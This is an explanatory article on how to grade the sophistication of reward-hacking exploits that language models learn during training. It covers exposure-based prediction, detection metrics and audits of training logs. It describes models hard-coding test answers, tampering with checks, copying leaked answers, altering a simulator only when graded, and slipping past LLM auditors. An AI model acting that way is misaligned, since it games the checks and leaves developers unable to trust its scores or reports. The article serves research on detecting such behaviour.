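# Measuring the sophistication of evaluator exploits discovered during training

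## What an evaluator exploit is and what it means to grade one

An evaluator exploit is a kind of output that scores well during an AI model's training but fails the standard the developers had in mind. Developers train language models partly by grading their answers and making well-graded answers more common. If the grader consistently makes the same mistake, the model can learn to write answers that trigger it. Researchers often count how frequently this happens, but the count doesn't measure how crude or clever a given exploit is.

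### How a model learns from scores

The policy is the model being trained, and the evaluator is whatever scores its outputs. In each round, the policy receives a prompt and samples several outputs, which differ because generation is partly random. The evaluator gives each output a numerical score. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats, often on the same prompts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this process as a light search over possible behaviours.

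Evaluators take several forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains against those predictions. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade outputs, often by comparing them with a reference answer. A rubric is a list of criteria for a prompt, which a judge checks one by one. A test suite runs a program the policy has written and compares the results with the expected ones. Automated evaluators are appealing partly because they cost less. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, while one from a strong AI model costs under a cent.

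Suppose a prompt asks for a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value. The prompt includes two examples, one where the list 3, 1, 2 gives 2 and one where 5, 9, 7, 1 gives 7. The evaluator tests only these two examples, and a program scores 1 if it passes both and 0 otherwise. Two wrong programs can both score 1. The lookup program returns 2 if the list has three entries and 7 if it doesn't. The sorting program puts the list in ascending order and returns the next-to-last entry. The sorting program works on most lists but fails when the largest number occurs more than once. Given 4, 4, 1, it returns 4 instead of 1.

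A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes it easy to see what happens next. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a cheaper alternative to methods that need an extra model, the critic, to estimate how well the policy should expect to do. GRPO compares the policy's outputs with each other instead. The policy writes a group of $G$ outputs to one prompt, the evaluator gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and output $i$ receives the advantage

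$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean score and $s$ is the standard deviation of its scores. A positive advantage makes an output likelier, a negative one makes it rarer, and the size sets the strength of the push. Say the policy writes eight programs: one correct, one lookup program, and six that fail the tests. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each failure gets −0.54 while the correct program and the lookup program both get +1.62. Nothing in the calculation separates those two. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, put the general point briefly: GRPO amplifies whatever the evaluator accepts.

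The formula also makes an exploit worth more where honest success is scarce. If six of the eight programs had passed, each would have earned only +0.54. The effect shows up in real training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with LLM judges as the only source of reward. Against the judges that were easy to fool, an accepted answer earned an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, and exploits took hold only on the hard problems. (The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.)

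### The gap between score and quality

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities: what the developers truly want, what a person concludes under time pressure, and the automated proxy that the policy trains against. Their programming experiment looks much like the invented example. A program earned its training reward by passing the two simplest tests for a problem, while the full suite, 34 tests on average, stood in for true correctness.

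For LLM judges, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the output, $B$ is the judge's bias (for example, towards long answers or answers that include assurances of their own quality) and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking, in their account, is a rise in the score that comes from $B$ while $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. But nobody observes $r_{\text{true}}$ directly.

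Researchers therefore estimate it with a reference evaluator, a stronger or independent grader that they keep out of training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of models as the reference evaluator. When the policy trained against a weak judge, that judge's scores rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Some of the improvement was real. A rising training score usually mixes better work with more exploitation, and researchers cannot determine the proportions from that score alone.

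The standard measure of an evaluator's leniency is its false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts as correct:

$$\text{FPR} = P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong})$$

The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the exploit rate, which is the share of *all* outputs that are wrong and accepted. Imagine that late in training the policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 500 are correct, 400 are wrong but pass the two tests, and 100 are wrong and fail. The false-positive rate is 400 out of the 500 wrong programs, or 80%, while the exploit rate is 400 out of all 1,000, or 40%. The false-positive rate also changes when the policy does, even if the tests stay the same. Early in training, when most wrong programs crashed, the same two tests might have accepted one wrong program in a hundred.

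A false positive becomes an exploit only if the policy can produce it again. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Errors like these give the policy no particular kind of output to learn. In another experiment in the survey, the grader wrongly accepted answers containing one particular word, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean training. When the word worked only half the time, the policy did not adopt it. The definition therefore refers to a *kind* of output, which excludes a one-off grading mistake but includes a bug that training has made the policy exploit habitually.

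The definition also needs a fixed standard of correctness. If the developers never cared about repeated numbers, the sorting program is correct. If they want valid reasoning as well as the right result, then a correct answer that rests on flawed steps is also a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi note. Lyu and colleagues counted an output as an exploit if it belonged to one of 14 known patterns, the judge accepted it, and a hidden rule-based checker marked it wrong. The checker agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses, which is good but means the reference evaluator still makes some errors.

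Most of the literature uses the broader term reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of coding agents, defines it as optimising a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. Reward hacking is the behaviour, and an evaluator exploit is the specific output the policy has learned to produce. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) distinguishes tampering with the grading, such as by overwriting the tests, from satisfying a verifier whose definition of correctness is flawed. Both count as evaluator exploits. The lookup and sorting programs are examples of the second, because they take advantage of how little the tests check without changing the tests.

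### Frequency, harm, intent and sophistication

The exploit rate of 40% doesn't show whether a reader would notice the exploits. The 400 wrong programs that pass could all be lookup programs or all sorting programs, and the rate would be the same. Anyone who can read code would reject the lookup program within ten seconds, but the sorting program might get past a reviewer who would have written it the same way. Gupta and Joshi report a real case near the obvious extreme, a training run in which 94% of outputs collapsed into the same two-word opening phrase with no answer after it. The judge accepted it, though it is hard to imagine a person doing so.

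How often a model exploits its evaluator also depends as much on the tasks as on the model. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks and in every run of one task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports exploit rates between 0% and 13.9% for 13 models on multi-step tasks with shortcuts available. These rates are useful for comparing models on the same tasks, but they don't rank the exploits by quality.

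The harm an exploit does depends on where the output is used. A sorting program that fails on ties is harmless in a practice exercise but does damage in software that awards contracts to the second-highest bidder. Wen and colleagues argue that an exploit that fools only the training reward does less harm than one that also fools people, because people can reject an output they recognise as bad. This holds when someone checks the output, but in an automated pipeline where nobody does, the lookup program could do as much harm as any subtler exploit.

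Intent causes more confusion, perhaps because clever cheating among humans is usually deliberate. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts older systems, which mostly found hacks by accident, with recent models, which often reason about how they will be evaluated and then act on that reasoning. It also describes the newer hacks as often very sophisticated and involving several steps. Both trends may well be real, but deliberateness and sophistication need separate evidence. A policy could reason explicitly that there are only two tests, decide to return the two expected answers, and write the lookup program, which would be deliberate but crude. It could also write the sorting program without reasoning about tests. The word "unintended" needs care too, because Wen and colleagues use it for misleading outputs that the *developers*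 did not intend, regardless of the model's own reasoning.

An exploit's sophistication depends on how much ability it takes to find and how much effort it takes to detect. Writers usually use the word without a scale. METR wrote of "increasingly sophisticated reward hacking" and listed kinds of behaviour, such as modifying the scoring code or getting hold of the answer used to check the work. But either of those could take one obvious line of code or a long, well-hidden chain of steps, so the kind of behaviour does not determine the grade.

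### Where the exploit came from

Grading an exploit as evidence about a policy makes sense only if the policy found it. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports a clear example, an exploit that nobody had designed or shown to the agent. When the benchmark's verifier was used as a training reward, the agent learned to insert strings of increasingly complex code into its actions. These overwhelmed the LLM judge inside the verifier and made it accept wrong results. A general style check stopped the exploit.

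Experimenters often plant exploits because natural ones are too rare to study. Lyu and colleagues found that only 19 of 174,760 responses from their starting model fitted any of the 14 exploit patterns. So before the scored training began, they fine-tuned the model on examples of the patterns, at doses of 0.3% to 4% per pattern in the main runs. This design works well for testing which loophole a policy will adopt, but it cannot show how clever an exploit the policy would have come up with, since the experimenters chose the candidates.

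An outside attacker's exploit is evidence about the evaluator. One study that Gupta and Joshi cover sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. On 28.5% of those tasks, an attacker with repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. With a single attempt, the figure was 18.4%. These results show that the tests are weak, but a policy in training may never write such a patch.

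These origins matter for measurement because results on planted exploits may not carry over to exploits that emerge in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that reads a model's internal activations. The method had scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, at separating bad programs from good ones on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On misleading programs that emerged from ordinary training, it did little better than guessing.

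### Five ways to grade an exploit

Five quantities can replace the loose word "sophisticated". Discovery effort is the amount of training, or the number of rewarded samples, needed before the policy adopts the exploit. It depends strongly on exposure, which is how often the starting policy produces the pattern multiplied by how often the evaluator wrongly accepts it. Detection rate is the share of exploits flagged by an auditor, a person or system that looks for exploits rather than scoring outputs. It means little without the rate of false alarms on honest work. Time to detection is how long a human of stated skill must work to catch the exploit. Transfer rate is the share of exploits that also work on an evaluator the policy never trained against. Grader sensitivity is how much the policy's behaviour changes when experimenters change only its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

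The five need not agree, as the two invented programs suggest. Programmers write the sorting program by mistake, so a policy that learned from human code would probably produce it from the start, at almost no discovery cost. Yet it takes some thought to catch, and it would pass any other test suite that leaves out ties. The lookup program is an odd thing to write, and training might take far longer to find it. It also depends entirely on which two tests the evaluator runs, so a policy that no longer expected those tests would have no reason to write it. The lookup program looks more sophisticated than the sorting program by discovery cost and grader sensitivity, but it is plainly cruder by reading time and transfer.

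## How hard the exploit was for training to find

An exploit can be graded by how much training the policy needed to find it, whether or not anyone would notice the result. Researchers disagree about when a policy has adopted an exploit. Lyu and colleagues date the onset to the first of two consecutive checks at which the exploit rate is at least five percentage points above its starting level. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, wait until a quarter of outputs are exploits at two consecutive checks, and Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, wait until half are. The same training run could have three different onset steps under these rules, so onset steps from different studies aren't directly comparable.

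### Exposure

GRPO learns only from outputs that the policy has actually written. If a pattern never turns up in a group, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce, however easily the pattern would have fooled the evaluator. If it turns up and the evaluator rejects it, its advantage is negative as long as anything else in the group passes, and training makes it rarer. A pattern can therefore grow only when the policy samples it and the evaluator rewards it. With $N$ responses per training step, the expected number of rewarded responses showing pattern $f$ is

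$$x_f = N \cdot p_f \cdot \text{FPR}_f$$

The propensity $p_f$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and $\text{FPR}_f$ is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern alone. Their product is the pattern's exposure. Researchers can measure both factors before training by sampling the policy and running the judge on responses that show the pattern.

Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step. Pattern A makes up 2% of them and the judge accepts it 61% of the time. Pattern B makes up 1% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The exposures are

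$$x_A = 256 \times 0.02 \times 0.61 \approx 3.1 \qquad x_B = 256 \times 0.01 \times 0.90 \approx 2.3$$

Exploit B fools the judge more often per attempt, but the policy gets about a third more rewards from exploit A, so it should learn A first.

The example is close to a real pair of runs. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on data in which 2% of the answers only asserted authoritatively that they were correct (A) and 1% promised a proof without giving one (B). The policy picked up B less readily than its share of the data suggests, so the measured exposures were about 3.3 for A and 1.4 or 0.9 for B. A took hold first in both runs, at steps 60 and 50.

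### Which loophole the policy found first

In their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against seven LLM judges. They measured how often each judge accepted each of their 14 patterns on 471 mathematics problems. They then rotated the seeding doses across three starting policies, so that each pattern was seeded at a low, a middle and a high dose while the judges stayed the same. If only the judge's weaknesses mattered, changing the doses should not change which pattern came first. They did 36 main runs of 300 steps each, including three controls without seeding.

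The policy adopted an exploit in 12 of the runs, and in all 12 the first one was the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. The first exploit had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, it was highest on neither factor.

Exposure has a smaller lead over the false-positive rate when predicting whether a policy exploits a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four core judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate. The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation. One judge scored 97.9% on ordinary answers and its base model scored 93.3%, but on hard problems the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three seeds and the base model in only one.

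Exposure also predicted when the first exploit would appear. The fitted relation between onset step $t$ and exposure $x$ was

$$\ln t = 5.64 - 1.03 \ln x$$

which is close to $t \approx 280/x$. Halving the exposure roughly doubles the wait. For the worked example, the relation gives step 87 for A, and step 119 for B if A had not been there. A simple explanation is that the policy needs a few hundred rewarded examples of a pattern before the habit sticks, and exposure is the rate at which it starts to collect them. The actual count before each onset ranged from 234 to 804.

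The 12 successes are not fully independent because they come from only three starting policies. The seeded patterns also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. Six further runs largely address these problems. Each had its own starting policy and only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. The researchers chose the pairs so that one factor alone would point to the wrong pattern, and they recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the pattern in all six runs. Every onset fell within its predicted 90% window but came early, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step. In four other runs, the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, much as a developer would patch a known hole, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three.

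### Difficulty and later takeovers

Exposure ranks the candidates, but it doesn't settle whether any of them takes hold. On the easy problems, where no exploit did, some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4. The group comparison in GRPO explains why. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of all responses, a pattern's average advantage is roughly

$$\frac{\text{FPR}_f - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

A pattern gains only when the judge accepts it more often than the policy's ordinary responses. Early in training, the easily fooled judges accepted 61% to 67% of responses to easy problems, so pattern A, at 61%, would gain nothing there. On hard problems, where the acceptance rate $q$ is about 22%, A's average advantage is 0.94 and B's is 1.64. Multiplying each advantage by the pattern's propensity gives 0.019 for A and 0.016 for B, so A's value is still higher.

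The same formula explains why the first exploit doesn't always last. As A spreads, $q$ rises towards A's own 61% and A's advantage shrinks to nothing. B, at 90%, is still above the average, so training now favours B if the policy still writes it. In one of the two real runs, B took hold 20 steps after A and had replaced it by step 300. In the other, the policy had stopped writing B, and A stayed. Across all the runs, a second exploit took hold in six, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first.

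Starting exposure cannot predict these takeovers, because it is measured on a policy that training has since changed. The takeovers also complicate any audit at the end of training, because the exploit that remains may be the one that fools the judge most reliably, while the easiest one to find has already disappeared. A log that covers the whole run is therefore needed to record how hard each exploit was to find.

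A pattern can also spread because it tends to appear in good answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any output containing a chosen three-token phrase. Since the verifier always accepted the phrase, exposure depended on how often the model wrote it, and common phrases tended to spread. Rare phrases spread if they usually appeared in correct answers, because training on those answers also reinforced the phrases, and died out if they usually appeared in wrong ones.

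### Finding a bias and learning to perform it

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* has similar evidence from open-ended tasks. Its training environment, CHERRL, adds a known bias to an otherwise ordinary LLM judge by raising the score by 0.5 whenever an output shows a chosen feature. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction following and on health questions, with four biases in each.

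To explain the differences in onset, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. The ratio is the odds of finding the feature in a successful output divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful outputs.

| Favoured feature | Instruction following: onset step | Odds ratio | Health questions: onset step | Odds ratio |
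|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 91 | 0.91 |
| Blessing phrases | no onset | – | 68 | 1.02 |
| Rigid format | 301 | 0.86 | no onset | – |
| Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 460 | 0.57 |

Within each task, features with lower odds ratios had later onsets, though each task has only three data points. Self-praise mostly went with weak answers early on, so training for quality discouraged the self-praise that the bonus rewarded. But an odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is, and self-praise may have come late partly because it was rare. The researchers suspect that rarity explains the two cases with no onset, which is also what we would expect if onset depends on exposure.

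The researchers call the ease of finding a bias its discoverability, and the speed with which the policy then amplifies it its exploitability. Most of the exploits spread quickly once found, but the rigid format did not. When asked to produce each feature, the untrained policy managed the particular words every time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. More reward didn't help much. Going from 20% to 30% of high-scoring outputs took about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. With a single difficult feature, this evidence is suggestive at best. But it suggests that a policy may discover early that a feature raises its reward and still take a long time to learn to produce it well, a delay that an onset step doesn't measure.

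### Grading the difficulty in advance

Researchers can also set an exploit's difficulty in advance. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this for models that had already been trained, using a word-guessing game. The models could open files in a simulated file system, one of which contained the answer, and opening that file counted as a hack. At level 0 the prompt gave the file's location. At level 1 the file was in the home directory among decoys, at level 2 it was one folder down, and at level 3 two folders down with decoys along the way. Level 4 added more clutter, and level 5 encrypted the file and put the key in a separate folder.

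Five models played 30 trials at each level, and they hacked less as the level rose. Two of them opened the file in every trial at level 0 and in none at any higher level. They probably never looked for it, because level 1 requires little more than listing the contents of a folder, and the models had a tool for that. The levels are a good example of a difficulty scale that doesn't depend on the results, but a hack rate on that scale reflects both whether a model can find the exploit and whether it searches for it.

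Roth and colleagues also ran sequences of ten games in which models kept their memory from one game to the next. Models often played several games before their first hack and then almost always hacked again. They found the exploit without any change to their weights, so the difficulty of finding it, measured in training steps, would be zero.

### Blind selection as the null hypothesis

The exposure formula does not depend on what the policy knows. It would apply equally well to a policy that chose among 14 strings at random and did not know that a judge existed. The formula therefore provides a natural null hypothesis, which one could call blind selection. Under this hypothesis, the policy produces variations, the evaluator rewards some of them, and the most frequently rewarded one spreads. If an exploit appears about when its exposure predicts, the timing is not evidence that the policy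 understands its evaluator, however clever the exploit looks.

A long search doesn't show understanding either. A meaningless string that the policy writes once in 100,000 responses takes a long time to find merely because it is rare. The gap between the observed and predicted onset is more informative. In the fit by Lyu and colleagues, the 90% window runs from a little over half the predicted step to a little under double, so blind selection would look doubtful only if an exploit appeared in less than half the predicted time.

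The null hypothesis doesn't rule out reasoning, because propensity can itself come from reasoning. If a policy thinks about its grader in 2% of its responses and writes an exploit each time, the formula gives a propensity of 2% regardless of what led to the exploits. If exposure accounts for the timing of the exploit, understanding isn't needed to explain that timing, but it may still be present.

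Deng and colleagues challenge exposure most directly. They recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with two planted loopholes and found that the initial hacking rate did not determine the onset of hacking. Some policies with a higher initial rate took longer to reach onset. Sampling more programs per prompt brought the onset forward, and starting with the easy problems could do so too. Prompt orderings chosen to delay hacking had onsets 96.6% later, on average, than four baseline orderings. How hard an exploit is to find evidently depends on the whole training recipe, so a comparison between models has to hold that recipe fixed.

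Yet their own predictor, the SimHack simulator, is also a model of blind selection. For each prompt, it tracks only the probabilities of a correct program, a hack and anything else, and updates them after each batch of rewards. Fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, it predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%. It has no term for knowledge of the evaluator, though its fitted parameters could absorb some of that knowledge's effects. The results are evidence that starting propensity is not a sufficient predictor, but they are much weaker evidence against blind selection.

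One finding is relevant to the lookup and sorting programs from the invented example. In one of the two environments, the prompt showed the example tests, and a program could earn full reward by passing only those. At first, programs that passed despite ordinary mistakes were fairly common and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded programs came to dominate. A likely reason is that hard-coding earns reward on every problem, while each ordinary mistake earns it only on the problem where it happens to pass.

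*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports measurements, taken before training, of where a real test suite accepts wrong programs on each task. Gupta and Joshi report that these false positives did not grow over 800 training steps, although the policy sampled them and the tests rewarded them. Exposure works as a predictor only for patterns that the policy can reuse across prompts.

### Exploits the policy almost never samples

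The evidence for blind selection comes mostly from small policies whose propensities researchers deliberately raised. Without seeding, the policy in Lyu and colleagues' experiment would have started at an exposure below 0.03, even with a judge that accepted every pattern. Their fitted relation would then put the onset beyond step 10,000, far outside the range it was fitted on. If selection is blind, such exploits should hardly ever appear in runs of ordinary length. It is still unclear whether a more capable policy could find them sooner by working out what its evaluator fails to check.

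Seeding may also change which exploit the policy finds. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone changed the problem's target number to one it could reach. A 7-billion-parameter model hacked only after fine-tuning on examples of hacking, and it disabled the check instead. The models also differ in size, which could explain why their exploits differed. The larger model was not quicker to find an exploit without seeding.

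To track how reasoning about the evaluator developed, Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against a test harness with three known weaknesses and periodically questioned it about the same set of programs. The model's ability to explain how a program could exploit the harness crossed their threshold near step 103, and sustained hacking began near step 164. When they later blocked two of the weaknesses, hacking concentrated on the third, and explanations of that exploit became more common 12 to 17 steps before the exploit itself did.

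Blind selection can explain much of this, even though it looks like a policy working out an exploit and then using it. A policy that already uses several exploits will shift to whichever one still earns rewards, whether or not it understands why. In one of their traced examples, the model was submitting an exploit by step 40 while describing it as a correct solution, and only at step 140 did it acknowledge that the exploit didn't solve the problem. In that case, the policy sampled the exploit before understanding it. The understanding may still have helped the exploit spread, which is a question for tests of grader sensitivity.

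A sharper test would start from an exploit that is absent from a large sample of the untrained policy's outputs. In Lyu and colleagues' set-up, a pattern absent from all 4,000 audit samples has an exposure of at most 0.19, which their relation between exposure and onset translates to an onset at about step 1,500 or later. If a capable policy adopted such an exploit by step 100 under the same training recipe, lucky sampling would be a poor explanation.

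## Whether auditors can detect the exploit

An exploit's detectability should be measured separately from how long a policy takes to find it, because a policy may need thousands of training steps to find an exploit that any reader would spot, or only a few to find one that nobody notices. Detectability is the share of an exploit's instances that a given auditor flags, using given evidence and at a fixed false-positive rate on honest outputs. The evidence might be the final output alone, or it might include the transcript of the model's reasoning and actions, the grader's code, or logs from the model's environment.

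### Detection rates and false alarms

Suppose the auditor gives each output a suspicion score $s$ and flags those that reach a threshold $\tau$. Its detection rate $D$ and false-alarm rate $F$ are

$$D(\tau) = P(s \ge \tau \mid \text{exploit}) \qquad F(\tau) = P(s \ge \tau \mid \text{honest})$$

Lowering the suspicion-score threshold raises both the share of exploits that the auditor flags, $D$, and the share of honest outputs that it flags, $F$. Papers on detection often call $F$ the false-positive rate, which is easy to confuse with the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts. Plotting $D$ against $F$ for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random guessing lies on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and a good auditor's curve rises steeply at the left. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen exploit gets a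 higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest output.

Many studies report only one threshold. A simple summary is then

$$J = D - F$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 100 points for a perfect auditor, zero for guessing, and negative for an auditor that flags honest work more often than exploits.

A detection rate alone can be misleading. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 programs, 20 are exploits. The first auditor flags 18 of the exploits (90%) and 833 of the 980 honest programs (85%). The second flags 12 exploits (60%) and 49 honest programs (5%). The first has the better detection rate, but its index, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, is 5 points, while the second auditor's is 55. Following up the first auditor's flags would mean reading 851 programs to find 18 exploits. Most of the second auditor's flags are false alarms too, because exploits are rare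 here, and the index doesn't show that.

Low detection rates also need to be compared with the false positive rate. If annotators flagged 14% of exploits and 12% of honest outputs, their index would be only 2 points, barely better than guessing.

Researchers can compare two exploits by setting the auditor's threshold so that it flags, say, 5% of honest outputs, and then measuring how often it detects each exploit. The honest outputs should answer the same prompts as the exploits. Otherwise the auditor may be reacting to the topic rather than the exploit.

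### What the auditor sees

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records what happens inside the infrastructure that runs and scores AI agents. Two of its cases show how much the evidence available to an auditor matters. In the first, agents had to group noisy billing records by customer. One agent wrote a program to do this from the provided data, while another found the hidden answers in a public code repository, downloaded them and reformatted them for submission. Both received full reward. An auditor who saw only the submitted file could not tell the copied answers from good work, but the transcript shows the download.

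In the second case, the record of the agent's actions did not reveal the exploit. The agent had to write a program that generates movements for a simulated two-legged robot. Its program altered the robot's physical model so that almost any movement would pass. The alteration happened only when the grader ran the program, and the agent had edited only its own file. An auditor had to read the program to catch the exploit.

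According to Zheng and colleagues, the transcript shows what the agent attempted, and the grader's code shows which attempts could have affected the score. The outcome record shows whether an attempt affected the reward, and the environment's configuration shows whether the opportunity for the exploit existed.

The paper also tests an LLM auditor that sees only the task description, the transcript and the final result. The auditor judges each run three times, and the majority verdict counts. It catches 35% of the exploits and flags 62.5% of the honest runs, so the index (the first rate minus the second) is −27.5 points. The paper reports a sample of 40 runs from 26 tasks, though these percentages fit 40 exploit runs and 40 honest runs better than 40 runs in total.

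Zheng and colleagues conclude that the transcript doesn't contain enough signal. But an auditor with no signal should score near zero, and reversing every verdict would have caught 65% of the exploits with a 37.5% false alarm rate. With 40 runs of each kind, chance alone would seldom produce a gap that wide. The LLM may have relied on misleading cues, such as suspicious-looking steps in honest runs. If so, a different model or prompt could do better with the same transcripts.

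With evidence from the infrastructure, BenchShield flagged 50 of 60 exploit runs and 3 of 84 honest ones, an index of about 80 points. This was a different sample, and 34 of the honest runs should be easy to clear because they only replayed the tasks' reference solutions. In the other 50, a live agent worked honestly on a task with a known loophole. BenchShield flagged 3 of those and abstained on 10. The extra evidence almost certainly helps, but we can't tell how much from these two tests.

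### Benchmarks for automated auditors

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) built a test set of 517 coding conversations, 249 of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, working from a list of 54 kinds of exploit. Three software engineers then reviewed them and accepted about 81%. The auditors were language models, which judged each conversation on its own or in a group of up to ten.

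GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45% on single conversations and 63% on groups. The paper calls this score a Detection Rate, but it is a macro F1 score, so 63% is not the share of exploits caught. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the auditor's flags that are right) and recall (the share of exploits it flags). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for exploits and the F1 for honest conversations.

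You can't work out an auditor's detection rate and false-alarm rate from its macro F1 score. On the benchmark's overall mix of exploits and honest conversations, an auditor that caught 12% of the exploits and never raised a false alarm would score about 45%. An auditor that caught 45% of the exploits but flagged 55% of the honest conversations would also score about 45%, even though it did worse than guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 resembled the first auditor. It missed most of the exploits, but everything it flagged was a real one.

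The improvement in groups suggests that auditors benefit from having something to compare. They also named the type of exploit more accurately as the honest share of the group rose from 25% to 90%. They were good at naming test tampering but poor at naming exploits that depend on context, such as the use of leaked information. Auditors often cleared a conversation because the user had accepted the work or because the agent had been open about its shortcut, so an exploit evidently doesn't need to be concealed to get past this kind of auditor.

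An auditor can also flag the right run for the wrong reason, and scoring only its verdict on the whole run would count that as a success. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with HackBench, where the auditor has to identify the individual commands that make up the exploit. The benchmark's 169 runs come from agents working on 13 machine learning research tasks. A typical run has over a million characters and 264 commands, of which only one belongs to the exploit. In 41 runs the exploit arose naturally. For the other 128, the researchers had a model insert an exploit into a real run and edit the later terminal output to match.

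Claude Opus 5 did best of the eight models. On average, it found 73% of the exploit commands in a run, and 70% of the commands it flagged were correct, for an F1 score of 64.9. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of the exploit commands, but only 55% of its flags were correct. GLM-5.2 came last with an F1 score of 32.3, even though it had inserted the exploits.

Every run in HackBench contains an exploit, so the benchmark does not measure the false-alarm rate on honest runs. An auditor that always reports a problem loses precision, but it is never penalised for accusing an honest agent. The inserted exploits may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Wen and colleagues, for example, found the internal detection method nearly useless on exploits from ordinary training. Both benchmarks also leave out any exploit that nobody recognised.

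### Reading the log of a whole training run

A policy in training produces thousands of outputs, and a habit can be obvious across them even when no single output looks suspicious. For example, one medical answer that ends with a blessing is unremarkable, but if answers rarely end with one early in training and nearly always do later, a reader will start looking for the cause.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes an LLM agent that acts as an auditor on CHERRL, the training environment that adds a known bias to an LLM judge. The agent reads the rubrics and the log of prompts, outputs and scores, but cannot see the bonus that the bias adds. It compares early and late outputs, guesses what has changed, and counts how often the suspected feature appears. It then narrows down the step at which the feature took hold.

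The researchers tested the auditor on the six runs with hacking. The best version detected the exploit in all six. It dated the onset to within 16 steps in five of them and was 82 steps late in the sixth, where the favoured feature was a rigid format that spread gradually. A simpler monitor missed three of the six exploits. It read three outputs, including the model's reasoning, at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately. Showing it the scores didn't help. General-purpose coding agents that could search the same logs also detected all six exploits, but dated the onsets less accurately. The ability to compare steps therefore probably mattered more than the auditor's special design.

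These six runs can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, and some of the detections counted in them are probably false alarms. On the health questions, hacking by self-praise began around step 460, but one of the general agents placed the start at step 158 on average. That counts as a detection, even though something other than the exploit presumably triggered an alarm 300 steps early. The two CHERRL runs in which no exploit took hold would be natural controls.

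### Loopholes that are harder to use but easier to catch

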